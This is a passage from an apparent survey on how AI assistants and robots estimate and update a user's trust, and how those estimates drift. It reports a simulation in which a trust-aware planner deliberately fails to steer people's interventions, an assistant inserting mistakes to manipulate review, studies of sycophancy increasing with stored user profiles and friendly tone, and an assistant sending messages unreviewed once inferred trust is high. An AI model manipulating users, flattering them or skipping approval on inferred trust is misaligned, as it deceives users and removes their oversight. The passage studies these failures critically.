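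A second formula gives the probability that a person steps in, depending on their trust and on the object. The robot uses it to infer trust from whether the person steps in. For example, high and low trust might be equally likely initially, with 80 per cent of trusting people but only 30 per cent of distrustful ones letting the robot take the glass. If a person lets the robot take it, the probability that they have high trust rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or 73 per cent. The probability would hardly change with a bottle, because nearly everyone lets the robot continue, just as it hardly changes after one of Mara's routine approvals.

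The robot chose its actions with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden and can only be estimated as probabilities. Chen and colleagues fitted the formulas to 222 people who had rated their trust at every step, then tested the planner with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, without giving it their ratings. It moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a planner that ignored trust moved the glass first. With the planner that considered trust, people stepped in to save the glass 31 per cent less often online and 71 per cent less often in the laboratory.

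This is good evidence that the order of the objects mattered, but weaker evidence that the robot accurately estimated any particular person's trust, because starting with the bottles would probably reassure most people. The laboratory data also showed that the same success raised trust more when it came early. The linear equation has no term for experience, so it can reproduce this only to the extent that trust was lower at the start. In the Beta model, the steps shrink with experience, but the order of events does not affect the final value. The estimate of Mara's trust would be 0.76 whether the two failures happened in her first week or last Friday.

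Because the model also predicts how the robot's actions affect trust, a planner can use it to manipulate people. In a simulation where the robot was 90 per cent likely to drop the glass and could also fail on purpose, the best plan was to start with the can and, if the person didn't step in, deliberately fail with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to step in for the glass. Similarly, Mara's assistant might put a mistake into a routine draft to make her read the next one. The update rule doesn't prevent this, so a designer who doesn't want it has to forbid it explicitly.

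Self-reports fit easily into linear Gaussian equations, though the robot in these tests didn't use them. The standard method is a *Kalman filter*, which averages the prediction and the report, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the equation predicts 0.76 for Mara with a standard deviation of 0.10, and she answers 0.60 to a question whose answers typically vary by 0.05. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty, so the report gets four times the weight of the prediction and the new estimate is 0.63. If the designer had set the prediction's uncertainty too low, her answer would have had much less effect.

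Some programs track only whether trust is high or low. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports that one such program's median estimated probability of high trust rose with people's own ratings, after both were averaged over three trials at a time. The median can rise this way even when the estimates for some individuals are far off.

### Keeping a range instead of a number

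Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, object that these probability distributions take more data to fit than most systems can collect from one person. Their program keeps a range of possible values without ranking them by likelihood. It widens the range as time passes and narrows it when the person acts or answers a question.

Suppose Mara reports her trust as 0.6 and her answers may be off by up to 0.1, so the range is 0.5 to 0.7. If her trust can move by up to 0.05 a week in either direction, the range after four weeks is 0.3 to 0.9. She then turns on automatic sending for one client, which the designer believes she would do only if her trust were above 0.5, so the range becomes 0.5 to 0.9. If she now answers 0.6 again, the range narrows to 0.5 to 0.7.

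Jeevanandam and Jain tried this on 20 people in a driving simulator with an automated car. For each driver, the program tracked whichever of trust, perceived risk and workload seemed to affect their use of the automation. It received a reading every second of whether the automation was on, and drivers rated all three states at some of the junctions. The researchers left out five drivers, three of whom hadn't switched between manual and automated driving during the part of the drive used to fit the model. For 11 of the other 15, the program's range was compatible with at least 75 per cent of the later ratings.

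Compatibility is easy to achieve with a wide enough range. One driver's ranges agreed with every rating but covered 38 per cent of the possible values, while another's covered only 0.4 per cent and still agreed with every rating, which is far more impressive. The method also assumes that the limits on change from the first part of the drive still apply later. For two drivers they didn't, and only half of the ratings were compatible. When no value fits all the evidence, the program refits its model and restarts from the driver's next rating.

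### Smoothing

The cheapest rule is *exponential smoothing*, which moves the old value a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), on inappropriate reliance on AI advice, includes a version that runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0:

new trust = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old trust

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong. With r = 0.1, ten right answers in a row bring the score to 0.65. One wrong answer then lowers it to 0.49, while another right answer would have raised it to 0.69. The wrong answer moves the score more only because the score is already high. At −0.65, a right answer would move it more. A long record doesn't make the score more stable, so after a thousand right answers, one wrong answer still lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

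A designer can fix this by reducing r as evidence accumulates. *PersonaVLM* (2026) describes an assistant that does something similar. Its numerical profile of the user's personality adapts quickly in the first conversations and more slowly later. The Beta model also smooths with shrinking steps. Mara's first success moves her estimate one eleventh of the way to 1, and a success after 22 e-mails moves it one thirty-fifth of the way. Slow adjustment suits personality, which seldom changes much in a month. It suits trust less well, because a mistake such as sending a client someone else's invoice can change the user's trust in an afternoon.

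Smoothing can update the estimate only when there is an outcome, and like the Beta model, it doesn't account for whether the user noticed that outcome. *Adjust for Trust* also tried a regression that predicts the change in trust after each interaction, and an even cruder rule that uses the AI's accuracy over its last five answers. The accuracy rule correlated only modestly with users' own ratings.

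### Letting a language model rewrite the estimate

In many conversational assistants, the update rule is an instruction to a language model to rewrite the stored profile of the user based on the latest messages. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes such a profile, which starts as a form with empty categories that a model fills in and refines as conversations accumulate.

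A language model can use evidence that a count of successes would miss. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) points out that trust may rest on beliefs about whether someone is able and willing to do a particular thing, and suggests that language models could pick up these beliefs without handmade rules. If Mara writes "You're fine with invoices, but I'll do the Hendry contract myself", a language model can record both her confidence about invoices and her decision to keep the contract. The Beta model would leave alpha and beta unchanged, because the message doesn't report a new success or failure.

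This method assumes that each rewrite preserves what matters, and that depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment, which it treats as a pilot, in which a model updated its memory of a user over eight rounds and was told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. According to the paper, this instruction imitates the bias of real memory systems towards keeping things, but it also makes the memory likely to grow whatever the model would do without it. Under such an instruction, the note that Mara trusts the drafts would stay in place through six months in which she gave no sign of trusting them, whereas an estimate stored as a range would have widened long before then.

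*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a user's recorded preference can also become stronger as a model summarises its own summaries and loses details. Mara's log might show that she approved three routine drafts without changes. The model might first summarise this as "she usually approves routine drafts", then as "she trusts the assistant with routine e-mail", and later drop the word "routine". The paper recommends keeping an unalterable record of the raw observations and measuring how far the current memory has moved from it. This would reveal the missing word, but not whether three approvals justified the word "trusts".

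Some designs use a model to rate trust and a formula to update the estimate. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate and keep private scores of how far they trust the other parties. After each episode, a model reads the transcript and rates every party from 0 to 1, with a sentence of evidence for each rating. A fixed smoothing formula then updates the scores, which prevents the model from rewriting the whole history at once. A designer could use the same arrangement to estimate a user's trust. The drugstore study by Sakuramoto and colleagues offers some support for having a model do the rating. Given only the transcript, a language model matched observers' ratings of rapport better than a combination of models trained on text, sound and video features.

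However, the instructions assign a neutral score of 0.5 to any episode that gives no clear evidence, so smoothing treats the absence of evidence as evidence of middling trust. If Mara's score were 0.9 and r were 0.2, five uneventful weeks with one update a week would lower her score to 0.63. A better rule would leave the score unchanged in such a week and increase its uncertainty.

### Comparing the rules

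| Rule | Data it needs | How it shows uncertainty | What a statement of trust by the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model | Success or failure of every task, and ratings from earlier users | A curve that narrows with every task | Refits the starting values and weights |
| Linear Gaussian model | Events, the user's actions, and ratings from a sample of people | Probabilities for each level of trust | Nothing in the robot tests; a Kalman filter averages it with the prediction |
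| Range of values | The user's actions and a first series of their ratings | A range that widens between observations | Narrows the range, or restarts it |
| Exponential smoothing | Success or failure of every task | Not at all | Nothing, unless the designer adds a step for it |
| Language-model summary | Conversations | Only through its wording | Becomes one more sentence to summarise |

Since clients rarely write back, the designer of Mara's assistant would be tempted to update the Beta model or a smoothing rule with approvals, which record reliance rather than trust. A range around her last answer doesn't depend on approvals and needs very little data, though the designer still has to guess how fast her trust can change. If the limit is 0.05 a week, the range would run from 0.3 to 0.9 within a month, and the assistant would have to ask her again to narrow it.

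## How the estimate drifts away from what the user says

One user of an AI companion told interviewers for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another was playing out a story in which a student's grades improved, but the companion kept going back to treating the character as a poor student. Both users had given the companion newer information, and it went on using the old. A trust estimate can go wrong in this way for at least five reasons. Each needs a different fix, and several may appear in one log.

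### Inertia

Suppose Mara's assistant uses the Beta model, starting from alpha 6 and beta 4, and has sent 200 e-mails without an objection. Alpha is now 206 and the estimate is 206 ÷ 210, or 0.98. She then finds a wrong total in an invoice and writes, "I no longer trust your figures." Guo and Yang's program would refit its weights if she entered a rating, but she wrote a sentence, which the assistant counts as one failure with a weight of 2. The estimate falls to 206 ÷ 212, or 0.97. She would have to send the same message 101 times in all to bring it down to 0.5.

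The estimate drifts because the rule gives every e-mail the same weight, however old it is. This works well when a user's trust has settled but very badly when she has just changed her mind.

The usual fix comes from online marketplaces. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) rates traders whose conduct might change, so it includes a *forgetting factor*, which shrinks the old counts before new evidence is added. If Mara's assistant discounts old evidence by 5 per cent with every e-mail, alpha can't grow much beyond 20, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on approaches 1 ÷ 0.05, which is 20. After 200 successes, the starting values have faded almost to nothing and the estimate is practically 1. After her message, alpha is 19 and beta is 2, so the estimate falls to 19 ÷ 21, or about 0.90. Eight such messages would take it just below 0.5.

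That is better than 101, but forgetting also limits how certain the estimate can become. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) worked out this limit in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. With a 10 per cent discount, the estimate never becomes more certain than the plain Beta model's estimate after eight observations. They also report a rule of thumb, which is to set the discount at 1/m if behaviour stays roughly the same over m observations, but they point out that nobody says how to find m. By that rule, a 5 per cent discount corresponds to 20 e-mails. Mara might send 20 in two days in March and take all of August to send another 20. Her trust probably doesn't change faster just because she is busy, so discounting by date makes more sense for her than discounting by e-mail.

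Forgetting also treats her sentence as one event among many, but a designer can instead treat it as a direct measurement of her trust. If the assistant asks how far she trusts it with figures and she answers 0.2, its estimate for figures becomes 0.2, whether it has sent twenty e-mails or two thousand. Its estimate for wording stays the same because she hasn't said anything about wording.

A Kalman filter accepts answers as measurements, but it can have the same fault. (Researchers have built such filters for people who supervise robot swarms, among others, as the references in Jeevanandam and Jain show.) Suppose the designer feeds in each approval as a reading of Mara's trust with a standard deviation of 0.15, and assumes that her trust itself never moves. After 200 approvals, the filter's own standard deviation is 0.15 ÷ √200, or 0.0106. She now answers 0.2, and her answers typically vary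 by 0.05. The weight on her answer is

0.0106² ÷ (0.0106² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.04

so the estimate falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. If the designer allows her trust to wander by about 0.02 between e-mails, the filter's standard deviation settles near 0.057 instead. Her answer then gets a weight of 0.56, and the estimate falls to 0.54. This is still far too high, because the approvals were never readings of her trust in the first place.

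Inertia is visible in a log when the estimate moves less in response to explicit statements about trust the longer someone has used the system. A filter allows a more precise check because it also calculates how large its prediction errors should be. Mara's answer was 0.78 away from the prediction, and the filter's standard deviation for that gap was about 0.05, so the gap was about fifteen standard deviations. If the filter's assumptions were right, a gap of more than three standard deviations would occur about three times in a thousand answers. A single gap of fifteen is reason enough to discard the prediction and restart the estimate from what she said.

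### One-sided evidence

The 200 successes are doubtful too, because the assistant recorded one whenever Mara didn't object, and people have many reasons not to object. Jøsang and Ismail warned that people may not bother to give feedback and that negative feedback is especially hard to get. Mara can fix a clumsy sentence herself in ten seconds, while explaining what was wrong with it takes her a minute.

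Suppose she is unhappy with one e-mail in five but objects to only one in ten of those. The log then contains objections to 2 per cent of e-mails. With a weight of 1 for successes and 2 for failures, the Beta model approaches 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.04), or 0.96. If she objected every time she was unhappy, it would approach 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. More e-mails won't close this gap, because they only narrow the estimate around 0.96. Forgetting older evidence won't close it either, because the recent evidence is just as one-sided.

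Courtesy makes the drift worse. If a rule raises the estimate when a user says "thanks" but doesn't lower it when the user leaves, the estimate rises even for someone who is polite but only wants to end the conversation, like Alex in the scenario by Wang and colleagues.

The easiest way to find this fault is to list every event that can change the estimate and note whether each one raises or lowers it. For Mara's assistant, an approval, a quick reply, a "thanks" and a week without complaints all raise the estimate, and only an open objection lowers it. The designer can then look for signs of doubt that the program discards. For example, if Mara rewrites a paragraph and then presses "approve", the log may record only the approval, even though comparing the draft with the sent text would show the change.

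A user's silence should make the estimate less certain, without raising or lowering it. To measure how much dissatisfaction goes unreported, the assistant can pick one e-mail in twenty at random and ask whether anything was wrong with it. If Mara finds fault with 10 out of 50, she is dissatisfied with about 20 per cent of the e-mails. The ordinary log shows complaints about only 2 per cent, so she keeps about nine complaints in ten to herself. The e-mails have to be picked at random, because asking only after a cheerful message would make the sample as one-sided as the log.

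### Summaries built on summaries

When the estimate is a written note, errors can enter before it is ever summarised. *The Personalization Mirage* gave 12 language models three facts about an invented person and asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Another model checked every claim about the person against the three facts and found no support for between 35 and 49 per cent of each model's claims. When the same models were asked to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, the checking model rejected at most 4.6 per cent of the inferences. So a designer gets a better note by asking what follows from Mara's messages than by asking for a portrait of her.

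Less is known about what happens to such guesses later. In the eight-round pilot described earlier, which was biased towards keeping old entries, the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a person who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The pilot covered only two invented people.

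The estimate drifts further when a system stores a tentative remark as fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that extract facts from conversations and store them. Both recorded a casual remark about the promotion of someone called Alice as a flat statement about her access rights. The products never saw a later conversation in which Alice lost those rights, and both kept the statement in all four test sessions. A simpler store that saved each message word for word kept the tentative phrasing.

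Five models wrongly granted 81 per cent of access requests when given a note that Alice's clearance "is admin", compared with between 0 and 40 per cent when given a note that she is "probably" an admin. If Mara's assistant first writes "Mara may be happy with the invoices" and later shortens this to "Mara trusts the invoices", the shorter note is likely to have more influence, though it has no more evidence behind it.

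Some products re-summarize their earlier summaries by design. OpenClaw, an AI agent, gives the model its previous summary "to re-distill with the current conversation", according to the instructions reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the gradual loss of detail "summarization drift".

Several teams have measured how much information is lost when conversations are compressed. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compressed ten long conversations about software to a sixth of their length, added new conversation and compressed them again. A model that could see the whole original answered 90.1 per cent of questions about it correctly. Working from the compressed versions, it answered 43.2 per cent correctly after one cycle and 36.8 per cent after three. Most of the loss came in the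 first cycle, and some of the loss may come from the added material, which gives a small model more to search through. The model did better on questions about the user's preferences, answering 62 per cent correctly after three cycles, but it could guess 32 per cent of these with no notes at all.

Instructions were lost more gradually. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) hid 20 unusual project rules in a conversation, such as a ban on a popular piece of software. One round of compression left 91 per cent of the rules, two left 62 per cent and three left 46 per cent. The model kept working and broke the forgotten rules without any sign of doubt. Mara's "I'll do the Hendry contract myself" is a rule of this kind. She says it once, and if compression dropped it, nothing in the later summaries would show that it was missing.

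These two studies measure forgetting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that rewriting itself does harm. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without any notes. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after every puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Newer models also declined when they managed their own notes over 400 steps on similar puzzles. GPT-5.5 fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 68, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 58 to 48, although Claude still did better than it had without notes. None of these experiments tested notes about a person's trust, which are very different from puzzle lessons.

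Errors don't always accumulate when a system repeatedly processes its memory. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a memory system through 20 rounds of reorganisation, and the share of invented content in new entries went from 27 per cent to 25. The system did lose about 12 or 13 per cent of rare facts. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) offers a plausible reason why systems differ. A system that keeps the original records can recover a detail it dropped, while one that keeps only the latest summary carries each loss into the next summary.

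The main remedy this suggests is to keep Mara's original messages and rebuild the note from them, never from the previous note. Removing duplicates is also safer than summarising. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), recall of user preferences rose from 56.7 to 70 per cent when the system only removed duplicates, though with 30 questions this could be chance. Keeping other records helps even when a false entry gets through. In *MemDoctor* (2026), 80 per cent of deliberately distorted entries were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The distorted entries raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer.

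An uncertain claim can lose its "perhaps" when a model compresses it. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested 60 uncertain claims, each written with the uncertainty either in brackets or in a labelled field, such as "certainty: unverified". With very little space, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty of 30 per cent of the labelled claims and 14 per cent of the bracketed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. The label clearly helps, but both models still lost the uncertainty of many labelled claims. Mara's designer would do better to store the certainty, source and date in a database that the model can read but can't rewrite.

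The designer can check an existing note by tracing each sentence back to the messages it came from. A sentence with no source is a guess. Where there is a source, the designer can compare it with the sentence to find qualifiers the summary dropped, such as "maybe" or "for routine ones".

### The feedback loop

Errors also spread through the conversation itself. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in an assistant's reply and tracked whether it spread through the assistant's memory or the user's next question. A user who reads "since you're happy with the invoices", for example, may ask the next question as if that were true. Repairing the memory removed 70.2 per cent of the remaining error, repairing the question removed 27.5 per cent, and repairing both removed 98.3 per cent. The study used 144 constructed conversations and two small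 models, and a program generated the follow-up questions, so real users might correct more or fewer errors. But the results suggest that a designer who fixes Mara's note should also tell her that it was wrong.

A trust estimate can sustain itself more directly by determining what the user sees. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for something similar in agents that learn from their own experience. A faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, and the agent draws its next lesson from the result.

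In an invented example, Mara's assistant sends 100 e-mails a month. As her score rises, it shows her fewer drafts before sending, from 40 at a score of 0.6 to 10 at 0.9. She always objects to one in five of the drafts she sees. The assistant counts every e-mail without an objection as a success, including the ones she never saw. It uses the same Beta model as before, starting at 0.60. The last column shows what the score would be if the assistant had shown her every draft.

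| Month | Drafts shown | Objections | Score at month's end | Score if she saw every draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 17 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Her monthly objections fall from eight to two, which looks like growing satisfaction. Her opinion of the drafts is exactly what it was.

The score would keep rising towards 1. If u is its distance from 1, which is also the share of drafts Mara sees, and q is the share of those she objects to, then objections make up q × u of all e-mails. With double weight for failures, the Beta model moves the score towards a value whose distance from 1 is 2qu ÷ (1 + qu), which is smaller than u whenever q is one half or less. So Mara could object to half the drafts she saw, and the assistant would still end up showing her almost none.

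The sign of a loop is that objections per e-mail sent fall while objections per draft shown don't. In the table, the first rate drops from 8 to 2 per cent between the first month and the last, while the second goes from 20 per cent (8 of 40) to 22 per cent (2 of 9). A designer who plots only the first rate will wrongly conclude that the system is improving.

To fix this, the assistant should count only the drafts that Mara saw, which in this example brings the score to about 0.67 however many it shows. It also needs to keep showing her some randomly chosen drafts, whatever the score. Without them, a score close to 1 would leave it with no evidence, and it couldn't notice if its work got worse. If it shows her ten a month and she has a one-in-five chance of objecting to each, the chance that she objects to at least one that month is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

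### Cues that outweigh statements

The faults so far concern how a program counts, stores or collects evidence. A language model can also be influenced more by how Mara writes than by her statement, even when that statement is in its input.

The clearest experiment on this concerns demographic attributes, not trust. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or economic status, and others didn't. All of them then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations these topics were neutral, and in others they matched a stereotype of one of 12 groups, such as women being interested in clothing design. The researchers used probes on the model's activations to read how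 it represented the user.

When users didn't state their race, stereotypes strongly affected some models. For Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 per cent of conversations about neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

A contrary statement reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. In several groups of Gemma's conversations, including those with white or non-binary users, the probe chose the stereotyped group 56 to 74 per cent of the time and the group the user had named only 24 to 39 per cent of the time. For Llama, the probe's answers mostly matched what users had said, except about gender, where they were wrong in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations.

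These percentages depend on the probes, which the researchers trained on introductions that stated the group outright. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on declared attributes did poorly at detecting inferred ones, so the exact figures may be wrong. Gemma's answers offer some support that doesn't depend on the probes. When simulated users asked for advice that depended on gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 8 to 26 per cent more of its answers than after neutral topics. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

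Asking a model directly was a poor test of what it had inferred about a user. When users asked questions like "What is my race?", the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group, even in conversations where the probes and the advice pointed to it. Mara's designer therefore shouldn't rely on asking the model how much Mara trusts it. The designer can learn more by giving the model an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to show Mara an invoice, and comparing the result with what she has said.

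Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected the models by *steering*, which means adding numbers to a model's activations to push them in a chosen direction. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a factor and added the result while the model was running. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the model's most probable estimate in more than 77 per cent of cases, and in all cases for many groups. When the factor was too large, the models answered with only the group's name. When the user had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" generally made the models' advice mention the stereotyped group even more often. Since steering worked when the user had stated a group, these results give another reason to ask users for that information.

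Newer models still respond to such cues. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five models, including Qwen3 and Phi-4, on conversations that differed only in cues to race, gender or age. The cues shifted film recommendations in four to seven of nine conditions, depending on the model. Removing the corresponding signal from the model's activations often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), leading models correctly inferred 48.9 per cent of preferences that fitted a stereotype and 33.0 per cent of those that went against one.

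Explicit statements do help. The speech models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) made little use of vocal cues about gender, but adapted well to men and women once gender was stated. They had more trouble with age, and most still adapted better to children than to adults after age was stated. These newer studies mainly examine how models use cues or statements alone, so they don't show how often models now follow a cue over a statement that contradicts it.

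An old note can outweigh a new message in much the same way. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user says something that makes earlier information out of date without referring to that information. For example, someone who cycles to work later says they have broken a leg. The best model passed 55.2 per cent of the tests. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) notes that a prototype built for these scenarios answered correctly 91 per cent of the time when asked whether the old information still held, but adapted its advice only 32 per cent of the time. In about two thirds of those failures, the new evidence was visible to the prototype.

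Mara's note might therefore read "doubts the figures" while the assistant keeps sending invoices without showing her. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) recommends marking old entries as active, replaced, contradicted or historical, because a model may keep using an old entry after a newer one arrives. The rule for a trust estimate can be stricter. Once Mara has made a statement about a task, the assistant should not change its estimate for that task based on inferences from her tone or habits until it has asked her again.

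### When words and behaviour disagree

One objection to that rule is that people's words can be less accurate than their behaviour. Mara may have written "I no longer trust your figures" in a bad mood. If she then approves thirty invoices without opening them, perhaps the approvals are the better guide to her trust.

People's behaviour carries information about their trust. In the online study behind *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), trust in an automated car was more likely to rise when people left the car in control, and tended to stay the same or fall when they took over. What people say about their trust can also be insincere. *TIP* (2023), a model of how trust spreads through teams of people and robots, has to assume that people report their trust truthfully.

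But how strong the behavioural evidence looks depends heavily on how the designer counts it. In the earlier figures, trusting users approve 99 per cent of requests and distrustful ones 95 per cent, so forty approvals favour trust by about five to one. If a distrustful user is twenty times as likely as a trusting one to write Mara's sentence, the approvals and the sentence together favour distrust by about four to one. But 200 approvals alone would favour trust by nearly 4,000 to one, and hardly any sentence could outweigh that. That figure assumes Mara made 200 separate decisions. If most of them were habit, the count overstates the evidence and makes the estimate too slow to change, as in the Beta model.

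She may also be approving the invoices for reasons other than trust. She may be checking the totals in a spreadsheet that the assistant can't see, or her clients may need their invoices by Friday whether she trusts the figures or not. Her past approvals may well be the best evidence of whether she will approve the next invoice, but they are weaker evidence of how much she trusts the assistant.

A conflict between Mara's words and her behaviour means that the record is missing something she can supply, not that the inference is right. The assistant might point out that she wrote on Monday that she no longer trusted the figures but has since approved thirty invoices, and ask whether it should keep showing them to her first. If she answers that she still doesn't trust the figures and approves the invoices because her clients are waiting, the estimate should stay low, and the approvals should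 stay in the log as reliance.

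## The harm done when inferred trust is treated as fact

A wrong trust estimate does harm only when it changes what the system does. If Mara's score is 0.9 when she would have said 0.6, her assistant may stop checking with her before it sends anything, leave out warnings, or start talking to her like an old friend. If the score is too low, the assistant may keep useful things from her or try to win her back.

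### Asking less and explaining less

Suppose a client asks Mara for last year's rate. The assistant drafts a reply agreeing to it and, because her score has passed 0.85, sends it without showing her. Mara would have refused, but she only finds out three weeks later, when the client pays less than she expected. By then she can't recover the difference without breaking a written promise.

Mistakes like this will matter more as assistants do more on their own. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes agents that start work without a prompt. In its sample screen, one agent needs the user to approve a slide deck, and another has drafted eight introductions for the user to send. If the second agent inferred that the user trusted it and sent the introductions itself, eight people would receive messages the user had not read. The user's screen would show one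 fewer question, and people rarely notice a missing question.

A missing caveat is just as hard to notice. Mara asks whether a clause lets a client withhold payment until a whole project is finished. A careful answer would be "probably, but it depends on which country's law governs the contract". The assistant's note describes her as experienced with contracts and happy with how the assistant interprets them, so the assistant answers "yes". That answer seems complete, and Mara can't tell from reading it that a caveat was left out.

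Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 language models on a similar problem by giving each one stored memories about an invented user, followed by a neutral question that called for an objective answer. When the memories described the user as an expert with a firm view, the models wrongly deferred to that view in 92 per cent of cases on average. A search program had picked out combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a case counted as a failure if any one of three replies went wrong, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, which is decent evidence that the memories caused many of them.

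Irrelevant memories also distorted the median model's answers 53 per cent of the time on questions designed to test for this. The worst combination was memories about someone's education affecting answers about their health. A note that Mara trusts the assistant's wording could similarly affect its answers about contracts, although she has never said anything about its legal judgement.

### Stored profiles and agreement

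Several recent experiments test more broadly whether a model agrees with people more once it has a profile of them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. Each student sent 90 queries on average. The researchers then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student could plausibly have asked about them. Each ended with a version of "Was I wrong?"

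Five models answered these questions with no background, with a student's real conversations, or with a short memory profile based on them. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer suggested that the person had done anything wrong. If an answer didn't, the researchers counted it as *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5 per cent of a sample.

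| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

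In the first three models, a profile of a few lines had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the experiment can't separate the profile's effect from the instruction's. In the two models checked, there was no significant link between how accurately the model had inferred a student's personality and how much its agreement rose, so there is no evidence here that a more accurate profile would have kept the advice honest.

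*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and the researchers measured how often the model agreed when it should have pushed back. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

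A profile of the wrong user made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from just having a profile. A long, unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, whereas generic conversations made three models more agreeable in Jain's study. The two studies used different models, filler conversations and questions, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. When the same conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect shrank to 3.87 points.

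Neither study tested a profile that said how much the user trusted the assistant. But a sentence such as "Mara trusts the drafts" would reach the model in the same place and form as these profiles. Models don't treat a description of someone's job and tastes as neutral background, so they probably wouldn't treat this sentence that way either. A designer can test this by asking the model the same questions with and without the sentence.

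Mara can't easily make this comparison herself, because the system never generated the advice she would have got without the profile.

### Taking a familiar tone

A model's tone and the content of its answers aren't independent, so a designer who warms the tone as the rapport score rises may also change the content. SARA, the conference assistant, adjusted its tone in roughly this way and could break social norms once rapport was high.

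In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on 93 per cent of a set of sycophancy-prone topics when the prompt framed the exchange as a chat with a casual friend. It agreed on 5 per cent with a neutral framing and 2 per cent with an expert framing. Topics chosen because they bring out sycophancy will exaggerate the difference, but it is still very large for a change of register.

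*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters that varied in agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters gave more sycophantic answers. GPT-OSS 20B showed a moderate tendency in the opposite direction, so designers have to test the particular model they use.

Suppose Mara asks whether a client was right to take offence at one of her e-mails. Her assistant, which has switched to its friendly tone, tells her that the client is being oversensitive. It might have pointed out that her second paragraph was curt if it had kept its earlier, drier tone. She enjoys the answer and doesn't apologise. If the client leaves, she will probably blame the client's temper, because she has no reason to connect the loss with a change in her assistant's tone.

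Familiarity can also lead a model to confirm shared events that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests, among other faults, whether a model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. If Mara writes "we agreed on 10 per cent off for Hendry, didn't we?" and the assistant answers "yes, back in March", she may put a discount in a contract because of a conversation that never took place.

### Holding back, and winning trust back

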